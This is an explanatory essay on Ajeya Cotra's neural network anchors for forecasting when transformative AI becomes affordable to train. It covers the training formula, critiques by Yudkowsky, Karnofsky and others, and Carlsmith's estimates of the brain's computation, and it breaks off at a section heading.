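# Neural network anchors: estimating the size and training cost of transformative AI from the human brain

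## What the neural network anchors estimate

The neural network anchors are three estimates of how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning an AI system that would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), proposed them in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She started from the amount of computation a human brain performs each second, worked out how large an artificial system of similar power would be, and used that size to estimate how much computation training it would take. By her economic measure, a transformative model trained in 2020 would have made the economy grow ten times as fast, so that it would have doubled by about 2024.

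Cotra wanted to know in which year an AI project might first be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model, meaning a single trained system that would transform the world once many copies of it were running. She therefore had to estimate how much computation the training would take and when somebody could pay for it. She used the neural network anchors for the first estimate, which assumes the architectures and algorithms of 2020 and a few years for researchers to work on the design. She treated later progress in algorithms separately, as something that lowers the requirement each year.

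### The six hypotheses

The unit of computation in these estimates is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the companion study from which Cotra drew her brain figure, defines it as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures its rate, in operations per second.

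Both researchers write large numbers in a shorthand in which 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, and 3e14 means 300 trillion. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e16 is one order of magnitude above 1e15, and a factor of about 30 is one and a half orders. The V100, a data-centre chip of that period, performs about 1e14 FLOP/s. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 1e23 FLOP, which would take a single V100 about thirty years.

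Cotra weighed six hypotheses that each tie the training requirement to something in biology. Under the lifetime anchor, training takes about as much computation as one brain performs between birth and the age of 32, which is 1e15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 1e24 FLOP. She raised this by about three orders of magnitude because artificial systems seemed to her to learn less efficiently than children. Under the evolution anchor, training takes as much computation as the nervous systems of all animals have performed since the first neurons, about 1e41 FLOP. The other four hypotheses use the brain to set the computation needed to run the model, then derive the training computation from that and the model's number of parameters (adjustable numbers). In the genome anchor, the parameter count equals the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. In the short-, medium- and long-horizon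 neural network anchors, it is the count one would expect of an ordinary artificial network that does that much computation. These three differ in how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has improved it.

Each hypothesis gives a probability distribution over possible values, and Cotra cut off the low end of each. She reasoned that if 1e23 FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least one with a massive economic effect. The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and very little of the others'. She then weighted each hypothesis by her probability that the smallest sufficient amount of computation lies roughly where that hypothesis puts it.

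| Hypothesis | Median training computation (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | about 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | about 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | about 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | about 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | about 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | about 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any of the six | no estimate | 10% |

The three neural network anchors together receive 65% of the weight. Cotra's own document gives 20% to the short horizon and 15% to the long one. A widely read summary by the research institute Epoch AI has these two figures reversed, which leaves the total unchanged. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay account of the method, writes that these three anchors drive most of the overall forecast. Cotra wrote that she had thought about them most and that they shaped her views more than the others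 did.

### Brains, networks and training

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical spike down a long fibre called the axon to its branching ends. There the spike usually triggers the release of chemicals, which cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the voltage of the next cell. The junction between the two cells is called a synapse. Cotra estimated that the human brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses.

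Synapses differ in strength. Neuroscientists often summarize the expected effect of one spike through a synapse as a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes over time with the activity of the cells on either side. Synaptic weights are the closest thing in the brain to the parameters of an artificial network.

An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. In the simplest design, each connection between two units has its own parameter. For each connection, the computer multiplies the incoming number by the parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two FLOP. A layer that connects 1,000 units to another 1,000 therefore has a million parameters and takes about two million FLOP to run. One run of the whole network from input to output is called a forward pass. In a language model, a forward pass processes or generates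 roughly one token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

A new network starts with random parameters and can do nothing useful. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples, scores its output against the right answer or another measure of success, and adjusts all the parameters slightly so that the network does better. Inference is running the trained network without changing its parameters.

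Training a model takes far more compute than running it once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. The two amounts are closely connected because most of training consists of running the network over and over. If we know how much compute a model takes to run, and how much data it must run on before it is good enough, we can estimate how much compute it takes to train. The neural network anchors use this reasoning to estimate the training compute for a model that nobody has built.

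### The training formula

Cotra's formula for the training cost is a product of four factors:

**Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the inference cost, the number of FLOP that the finished model uses per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. Cotra uses this unit because a computer can run the same model quickly or slowly, and speed alone should not make a model count as larger. People read ordinary prose at about three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. If a model runs on a thousand times as many FLOP/s as the brain but also reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, it uses the same number of FLOP per subjective second as the brain. Cotra bases the value of F on the brain, with an allowance for the difference between brains and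 the networks of 2020.

P is the parameter count. Cotra derived it from F, reasoning that networks of a given type tend to perform a fairly constant amount of computation per parameter.

K and α come from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to measurements of how a network's performance changes with its size, training data and training computation. In Cotra's formula, a model with P parameters needs K × P^α data points. The exponent α determines how fast this number grows with P. Doubling the parameters would double the data needed if α were 1, but multiplies it by about 1.7 at Cotra's central value of about 0.8.

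H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. It sets the length of one data point. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback as soon as that word arrives. Epoch AI suggests that if the task is to answer true or false about a sentence, the horizon might be the length of that sentence. If success is clear only after months of work, the horizon could be months. Neither the brain nor the scaling laws provide a value for H, so Cotra had to set it by judgement.

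F is in FLOP per subjective second, H is in subjective seconds per data point, and K × P^α is in data points, so multiplying them gives a total in FLOP.

Cotra worked through a smaller case, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Since people need hours of play to get good at a new game, she set H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, which gave her an F of 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and a P of 3e9 parameters. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, such a model needs about 65 billion data points, each an hour of play, and the whole product is about 2e25 FLOP. (Cotra's line of arithmetic has 1e11 where P belongs, evidently a slip, because only the 3e9 that she states just before it yields her total.)

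For a transformative model, the chain from the brain to the training cost runs as follows:

1. The human brain performs about 1e15 FLOP/s.
2. The model's inference cost, F, is about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, one order of magnitude more than the brain's.
3. The parameter count, P, is about 3e14, which is F shifted down by one and a half orders of magnitude and falls within the range for the brain's synapses.
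4. The training data amount to K × P^α data points, each of them H subjective seconds long.
5. The training computation is F multiplied by all those subjective seconds. Its median is about 1e31 FLOP for the short horizon, 3e34 for the medium and 1e38 for the long.

The three anchors share the same F, P, K and α, so the gap of seven orders of magnitude between the short- and long-horizon ones comes almost entirely from differences in H.

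These figures are all central values from wide ranges. Carlsmith found anything from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s plausible for the brain alone. Cotra gave each quantity a probability distribution and multiplied the distributions, so multiplying the central values by hand only approximates her medians. For example, the formula gives about 2e35 FLOP, roughly seven times her median, with K and α as in the video-game case and a horizon of about nine subjective hours, which is typical of the medium anchor.

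Cotra dated the report July 2020. She published it as Google documents, marked as work in progress, to collect comments, and said it did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. It was still a draft when she discussed it in May 2021 on the AI risk podcast AXRP, in the episode *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Its median forecast of about 2050 has held up poorly. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander attributes this mainly to her forecast of algorithmic progress.

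Cotra called H "currently my biggest source of uncertainty" among the quantities in the formula, and she considered every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. The technical reviewers who had read the report by the time Karnofsky wrote about it also found its treatment of H the most contentious part of the analysis.

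## Why the human brain sets the size of the model

Cotra set H by judgement but based F, the compute needed for inference, on the brain. She presents this as an assumption made "on priors", meaning without evidence from a working transformative model, since none existed. Several premises support the assumption, and critics have mostly challenged them one at a time.

### The argument

The brain is the only known system that can do the full range of work that people do. Cotra told AXRP that she has in mind a "virtual human", a program that does whatever a remote worker can do, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She believed such a program would have been transformative if somebody had trained it in 2020. She did not expect anyone to build exactly that. A transformative model could be better than people at some tasks and useless at others, and it might be somewhat less capable overall.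 But she thought a system far below human ability on many dimensions would not have transformed the 2020 economy, so human ability is sufficient and probably not far above the minimum needed.

To get from the brain's abilities to an amount of computation, the argument also needs the premise that a computer matching the brain's computation could do the same tasks with the right program. The computer does not have to copy the brain's biology. Adam Marblestone, a Google DeepMind researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, distinguished the FLOP/s needed to capture everything a brain does, including maintaining its own tissue, from the FLOP/s sufficient for a "task-functional model" of it (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*).

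The premise is that some program of about the brain's size can, in principle, do what the brain does. Training is the way to find such a program. Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith's short introduction to his study, describes training as a way to get software that programmers would not otherwise know how to write. It is a further assumption that an ordinary trained network can hold such a program without being much larger than the brain, and Cotra covers it with an allowance for less efficient designs.

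Cotra uses the human brain as an existing example because no theory gives the size of network that a task requires. Nobody can calculate how many FLOP a network needs to run a laboratory the way an engineer can calculate how thick a beam must be to carry a load.

Computation can be measured, whereas people disagree about how to measure AI's abilities. Cotra gave this disagreement as her reason when Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why she had not extrapolated from what AI could do fifty years ago, twenty years ago and today. She had heard that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs, so transformative AI was a thousand years away, and also that AI had solved vision, hearing, movement and language, so somebody only had to put the pieces together. Progress could also be measured on a scale from bees through fish and birds to primates, or from babies through toddlers to schoolchildren, and each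 scale gives a different forecast. Filan suggested that the precision of measuring computation might be false, and Cotra accepted that her real uncertainty was wider than her model's. She still thought the anchors were informative, since she was unsure between 10 and 80 years rather than between one and a thousand.

### Bees, mice and ravens

A single example cannot show that computation and ability go together, so the argument also draws on animals. If the amount of computation is a good guide, a network that does about as much computation as a bee's brain should be about as capable as a bee. Cotra thought that image-recognition models of roughly that size were comparable with bees at visual tasks. She also judged AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, to be about as impressive as a honeybee. Scott Alexander, reviewing her report in *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, said he had no idea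 what this meant, and asked whether the two were supposed to be equally impressive at winning online games or at stinging people.

Cotra used the comparison mainly to rule out very large errors. She reasoned that if training a transformative model took ten orders of magnitude more computation than she estimated, the models of 2020 should have been far less capable than a fruit fly, whose brain is a hundred times smaller than a bee's. If it took ten orders less, they should have matched primates or large birds. Neither seemed true to her. The check is loose, and she tested only whether the model size could be badly wrong, taking for granted her assumptions about how training computation grows with size.

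During an internship at Open Philanthropy, Eleni Shor (writing as guicost) tested the bee claim more carefully in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*. Shor chose few-shot image classification, in which a classifier is given only a handful of labelled pictures from each category before sorting new ones. The bee figures came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Each bee flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, and then had to choose among four others, one of which marked a tube leading to sugar water. The bees had spent three days learning to find the picture identical to the sample. When the experimenters switched to pictures that shared only a category with it (a different landscape, say), the bees still chose correctly about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Shor estimated that the bees saw the pictures at a resolution of only about 20 by 20 pixels.

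Shor compared the bees with a small neural network that Lee and colleagues published in 2019. The network sorted pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into five categories after seeing one example of each, and it was right 73% of the time. Shor estimated that the bees would have been right about 55% of the time with five categories. The network used about 2e7 FLOP per picture. A bee's brain has around a million neurons and a billion synapses. Using Carlsmith's method for the human brain, Shor estimated that the third of the bee's brain most involved in the task does about 4e9 FLOP/s. At five seconds per choice, that is about 2e10 FLOP, a thousand times as much as the network used.

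The five seconds are a guess, and the comparison is unfair to the bee. Researchers had optimised the network for this task alone, while a bee also uses its vision to detect movement and judge distance, and learns a new task from far fewer examples. Rohin Shah, who edits the Alignment Newsletter, guessed that a fairer comparison would cut the network's advantage to about 20 times. Shor concluded that the result broadly supports Cotra's approach, because a factor of a thousand is not much larger than the uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimates. I think that is generous, because a test that tolerates a thousandfold gap can catch a gross error but cannot show that a transformative model needs ten times the brain's computation rather than a tenth. Shor's gap, applied literally to the human brain, would put a transformative model at between 1e10 and 1e14 FLOP/s, well below Cotra's central estimate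 of 1e16.

The evidence is thinner for larger animals. Cotra's bee-to-mouse range for her video-game model was a guess about what the task requires, and nobody had compared a mouse with a network on it. Some later readers argued that AI had already matched ravens, earlier than her method would predict, citing image models that perform about as well as the primate visual system. Others did not accept that any existing system was as impressive as a raven. The dispute was hard to settle because a bird that solves problems in the wild and a program that labels photographs have few tasks in common. It also brought back the problem with the vertical axis that Cotra had hoped to avoid.

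### Earlier forecasts from the brain

Forecasters had used the brain in this way for decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it fairly well and robot-vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program of the time needed about a hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about 1e9 instructions per second. The whole brain is around 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 1e14. Moravec gave this estimate in his 1997 article *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, where he expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had put the brain at about 1e13 operations per second and forecast human-level AI by 2010.

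Moravec's hardware forecast was good. According to Astral Codex Ten, in 2008 computers reached the power he had projected for 2010. Yet human-level AI did not arrive in 2010. His estimate of the brain's computing power was two orders of magnitude below Cotra's, but that gap would account for only a few years' delay. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, wrote in 2001 that human-level AI would arrive in 2023.

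Cotra told AXRP that forecasts of this kind generally pointed to some time between 2010 and 2030, and that they were too early because they estimated when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap, perhaps $1,000 or $10,000, but left out the cost of finding the program to run on it. Cotra's method adds that cost and uses the brain only to set the size of the finished model.

This repairs the flaw in Moravec's reasoning but gives no new support to the number he started from. It also doesn't remove the suspicion that forecasters arrive at whatever dates they like. Yudkowsky, whose main objections come next, cites Platt's law, a half-joking rule that any forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Moravec's forecast put it 22 years away, Kurzweil's also 22, and Cotra's about 32. When Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, fitted a line to a collection of past predictions, the full set did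 not follow the rule well. The fit improved after he dropped every prediction later than 2100, a cut he admitted was arbitrary, and the median forecast was then 25 years away. At most, this is a reason to distrust the forecasters, and it has no bearing on the premises about the brain.

### Do brains and machines spend computation alike?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that the brain is no guide at all. The essay is an imaginary dialogue in which Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues with Moravec, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy and others. Its central argument is that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a program that can do everything a person can) will also run on 20 watts, or that it will arrive once computers can draw that much power. We know how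 cells burn food and how chips use electricity, and the two processes are so different that the comparison is worthless. Yudkowsky writes that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". In his view, brains and AI systems also use computation in very different ways, and comparing them looks reasonable only because we understand neither.

This is an objection to the premise that, without a theory, an existing example is the best guide. If nobody knows how the first AGI will use its computation, the brain's figure may be no better than any other number.

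Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take an anchor based on watts seriously if watts behaved as computation does. According to his conditions, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, there would have to be a sensible measure of power use that left out waste, and no better measure available. AI would also have to improve steadily as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at about the power use of insects, and start to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition just as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the human brain's. He thinks computation meets these conditions and watts do not.

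I think Yudkowsky's argument refutes the simplest version of the premise, that the brain is a guide merely because it is the only example. Karnofsky replies with further evidence that neural networks improve with more computation and that their abilities have roughly kept pace with those of animals with brains of similar size. The first point is well supported, but the second depends on comparisons like the one with bees. His reply can therefore support an estimate accurate only to within a few orders of magnitude.

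Alexander told a story to make a related point, that computation might be as irrelevant to intelligence as a ship's length is to reaching space. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space, notices that the Moon already does so, and concludes that a spaceship must be as big as the Moon. Ships had been doubling in length about every 18 years, so the scientist extrapolates and arrives at 2052. Alexander adjusted the numbers for fun to match Cotra's median exactly. Ships did get longer, but people reached space with rockets.

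According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra answers that computation can substitute for understanding in a way that length cannot. Researchers with almost no idea what they were doing could in principle use an enormous amount of computation to rerun something like evolution until it produced a mind. Better ideas reduce the amount needed. I find this a persuasive reason to count computation at all, but it gives no reason to expect the amount needed to fall to the brain's level and stop there.

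Alexander was more impressed by comparisons of evolved and designed things, which Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, had collected. The gap in performance between pairs such as eyes and cameras, or leaves and solar panels, is usually a few orders of magnitude. But Christiano's estimates of the gap span five orders of magnitude, and the gap for solar panels has been changing as the technology improves.

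### New methods

Yudkowsky also disputed the assumption that a transformative model would be an ordinary network made larger. He expected the builders of AGI to use computation in a different way, rather than run ten trillion rounds of training on a model with 300 trillion parameters using more efficient algorithms. In his dialogue, Open Philanthropy replies that the estimate already allows for better algorithms, which halve the computation required every two or three years.

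He tested this reply against the past. On such a trend, deep learning would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers using only 2006 methods should have been able to match any 2021 result with about 50 times the computation. They should also have been able to reach professional level at the board game Go with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players. He thought this absurd. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, similarly asked whether 1960s-style chatbots could compete with GPT-3 no matter how much they were scaled up.

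I think Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, is about right that each algorithm has a range in which more computation helps, and that the gains fall off steeply beyond it. In his view, new algorithms matter mainly because they extend the range. According to figures that Christiano gave in the same discussion, modern algorithms would have let a team win the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than a thousand. Hardware therefore mattered more for winning in 1995, but better algorithms were essential for reaching the standard of 2015, because no affordable amount of hardware would have brought the 1995 algorithms up to it.

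Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, pointed out that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few. He attributed most of the progress in AI to computation, which also let researchers run the experiments that led to better algorithms. If he is right, researchers tend to find suitable methods soon after the computation becomes available, so it is worth estimating the amount of computation needed even though nobody can name the methods in advance.

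Karnofsky accepted that new approaches were possible but thought Yudkowsky was too confident that one would dominate by 2040. Deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and the frequent changes of direction before 2012 may have reflected how little was working. Several years later, Astral Codex Ten judged that most of the assumptions Cotra's contemporaries challenged had held up, and credited her with foreseeing how far scaling would go. Yudkowsky better predicted which way timelines would shift, since he expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did.

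### Complexity, and what the brain can bound

Other sceptics complain that the anchors make AI look too easy. Cotra told AXRP that the usual objection to the central brain estimate is roughly that the brain is so mysterious and impressive that it must do far more computation than a simple count of synapses suggests.

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the brain's complexity and efficiency are very weak evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build. He says evolution tends to produce things that are complex, hard to understand and efficient, even where a simple, wasteful design would work almost as well for human purposes. A bird is much more complex than an early aeroplane, and people learned to fly without understanding birds in detail.

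Kokotajlo argues against an inference that sceptics draw from the brain, and I think he succeeds. He does not dispute the brain's use as a reference for size, but his analogy does not show how large a crude design must be. Aeroplanes use much more power than birds, and a bird's weight would have been a poor guide to an airliner's. Flight required enough power for the weight, and birds were a useful benchmark only for quantities like that ratio. Yudkowsky raised the question of whether computation plays the same part in intelligence.

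Karnofsky also defends the method by claiming less for it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard. The method treats transformative AI as the product of one huge training run by brute trial and error, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone will build it that way. He expects many narrower systems to spread through the economy and grow more general as money, data and new designs accumulate. He also grants that computation is probably not the only obstacle, since suitable training data and environments may be hard to find, and that ideas from neuroscience could make the giant training runs unnecessary. Unlike a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature, the anchors are not meant to include every major influence on AI.

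He uses them to set limits. If people can one day afford to train a model ten times the size of the brain on very demanding tasks, and have had decades to work on the other obstacles, he would be surprised if transformative AI had still not appeared. This argument assumes only that somewhat more computation than the brain uses would be enough, not that brains and networks spend computation in the same way. Yudkowsky's energy comparison therefore weakens it much less than it weakens a best guess. Kosoy similarly argued that if evolution found the best algorithm, AI will match the brain with equal computation, and if evolution did not, AI could match it with less.

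But the brain shows only that a certain amount of computation can be enough, not that a smaller amount would fail. Cotra's distribution also gives low probability to models far smaller than the brain, which she has to justify with the animal comparisons and the absence of a transformative model in 2020.

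## How much computation the human brain performs

Cotra took her central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain from Carlsmith, who has a background in philosophy and consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. He warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low figures than their field as a whole. Neuroscientists know too little about how the brain processes information to calculate the answer directly. For example, biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since the 1980s, yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like a real worm across a wide range of conditions. Carlsmith therefore made rough estimates in four ways and compared them.

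### What "enough" means

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, considering only the task's inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code to solve it within an hour, and, within a week, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature*.

Carlsmith's (2020) summary of the study, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the brain to the only bridge over a river. An engineer who wants to build a second bridge out of brick can calculate how many bricks would do the same job as the first bridge's steel. If the answer is 100,000, then that many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

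The estimate assumes that the computer has the right software, plenty of memory and fast connections between its parts. Memory can be the main obstacle. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he had nowhere to store 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

Saying that the brain "performs" 1e15 FLOP/s is shorthand, because neurons do no floating-point arithmetic. The equivalent number of FLOP/s depends on how closely a computer has to imitate the neurons.

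### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith gave most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's cells in just enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. A process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

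Most signals between neurons pass through synapses. A neuron has on average 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, which gives 1e14 to 1e15 in the whole brain. The estimate also depends on how often spikes arrive at each synapse. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. These recordings may overstate the average rate, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. One estimate is that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

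Carlsmith estimated how often neurons fire on average mainly from the energy that spikes use. Lennie's 2003 study of the energy budget of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, put the average at 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 on assumptions that all underestimate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The research group AI Impacts combined several kinds of evidence and settled on 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which Carlsmith narrowed to 0.1 to 1.

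These rates are much lower than those in many earlier estimates. In 1998, for instance, Nick Bostrom estimated that the brain performs 1e17 operations per second, assuming 100 spikes per second at each synapse. With Carlsmith's rates, Bostrom's method would give an estimate 100 to 1,000 times lower.

The central calculation is then:

- 1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second
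- 1e13 to 1e15 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

With the upper rate of 2 from AI Impacts, the top of the range doubles to 2e17.

The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike counts a single addition, in which the computer adds the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage when the spike arrives. An artificial network also has to multiply, because its units send numbers of varying size, whereas a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition need not be precise, since a synapse has a limited number of distinguishable strengths, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be enough.

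The high figure of 100 FLOP is mostly a safety margin. Its largest specific component is the 40 FLOP that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted to model how a synapse's effect on the receiving cell rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith wasn't sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind, and two of the experts he consulted thought that a model could summarise this effect with little computation or leave it out.

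The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that a synapse needs no computation while no spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. At one update per millisecond and 1 FLOP per update, the synapses alone would need 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith saw the computation spent on idle synapses as an engineering problem that better hardware could avoid, but he listed this assumption first among the ways his range could be too low.

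### Firing decisions, learning and other signals

A model of the brain must also work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might look like a small extra. But a neuron adds up its inputs continuously, and a simple simulation has to check perhaps a thousand times a second whether the total has crossed the threshold. The cost therefore depends on the model of the neuron:

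| Model of the neuron | How it works | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, a unit common in artificial networks | passes on a positive total and outputs zero otherwise, every 10 ms | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich's model | two equations that reproduce many known firing patterns, every 1 ms | 13,000 | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | tracks the electric currents through the cell membrane, every 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 1e17 |

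Carlsmith took the Izhikevich model as a reasonable default and thought the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than necessary, partly because simpler models predict real neurons fairly well. In one review, simple models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex. But the experimenters kept the cells in a dish and injected current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the branches. Other evidence comes from a circuit of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Simulated versions with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produce nearly the same rhythm, so a model need not copy every detail of the biology. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, pointed out that some of the detail lets it switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models can't do.

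Estimates of the brain's computation include learning because the brain can learn new tasks. In the simplest models, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the spikes on either side of it, which takes about 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Some changes are so slow that they add almost nothing. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where many synapses form, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Lennie estimated that ordinary signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, so if computation is roughly proportional to energy use, learning should less than double the total computation. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning and called it one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

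Carlsmith concluded that the brain's other signaling mechanisms matter to thought but add little to the FLOP/s estimate. Neurons release neuropeptides, larger molecules that drift to whole groups of cells, but releasing a single packet may take about 400 spikes. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons but use only about 3% as much energy each. The argument is weakest for electrical synapses, where current flows directly between cells. A model might have to update these every millisecond, and they would then account for most of the FLOP/s unless they were about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. Here Carlsmith relied on his impression that neuroscientists think electrical synapses are minor.

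The budgets for synapses, firing and learning each run from about 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Adding them would give 3e13 to 3e17, but Carlsmith kept the rounder range because he considered the extra precision misleading. The agreement between the three is less impressive than it looks, because he started from 1 FLOP per spike and then checked that a hundredfold margin would cover the more elaborate models. The range reflects how much margin he thought wise and is not a statistical interval.

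Counting parts can also give too high a figure. A V100 chip has about 2e10 transistors that switch about 1e9 times a second. Budgeting 1 FLOP per transistor per switch would give 2e19 FLOP/s, although the chip performs about 1e14. A count of the brain's parts may be too high for a similar reason. Activity in local networks of thousands of neurons seems to vary along only about ten independent dimensions, perhaps because neurons are noisy and many of them must carry the same message. A computer doesn't have this noise, so it might need far fewer operations. Carlsmith said he would have looked into this first if he had had more time.

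### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measures the FLOP/s the computer uses to do it, and scales that figure up in proportion to the size of the whole brain. This avoids guessing which biological details matter.

Moravec estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina, which he thought performed 1e9 calculations per second. Carlsmith considered five ways to scale up: by mass, volume, energy use, neurons and synapses. The brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as the retina but up to a million times as many synapses, so Moravec's retina figure gives an estimate of 1e12 to 1e15 calculations per second for the brain.

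Moravec counted only the detection of edges and movement. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to come, and adapts to light levels. Newer models are built to predict the spikes that retinal ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, send to the brain. Carlsmith estimated that two such neural networks, one for salamanders and one for primates, need about 1e7 and 1e8 FLOP/s per cell. With a million such cells, the human retina would need 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s.

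These figures depend heavily on how many output cells the network models, because nearly all the computation in the salamander network happens in its first layer, which all the output cells share. In a typical experiment with 5 to 15 cells, the network uses about 2e9 FLOP/s per cell, and this falls to 1e7 only if it models 2,500 cells. Nobody had built a version that covered a whole retina. Carlsmith took the results as weak evidence that his range was too low.

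He also based an estimate on the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, using about 1e9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching them takes about 1e10 FLOP/s. The primary visual cortex, which handles the early stages of vision, contains between 0.3% and 3% of the brain's neurons. Scaling up in proportion to neuron count gives only 3e11 to 3e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

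That estimate is certainly too low, because the cortex does much more than label pictures. A mouse's movements and its sense of where it is in a maze both change activity in its primary visual cortex. In one experiment on monkeys, the picture shown explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the 307 neurons recorded. People also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing and cope better with unfamiliar views. An estimate must therefore adjust for the share of the cortex that does classification and for how much larger a network with fully human vision would be. If the two adjustments multiplied to 1,000, the result would be about 1e15, but nobody has measured either of them. Carlsmith concluded only that the visual cortex gives weak evidence that his range is not much too low.

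### Energy and communication

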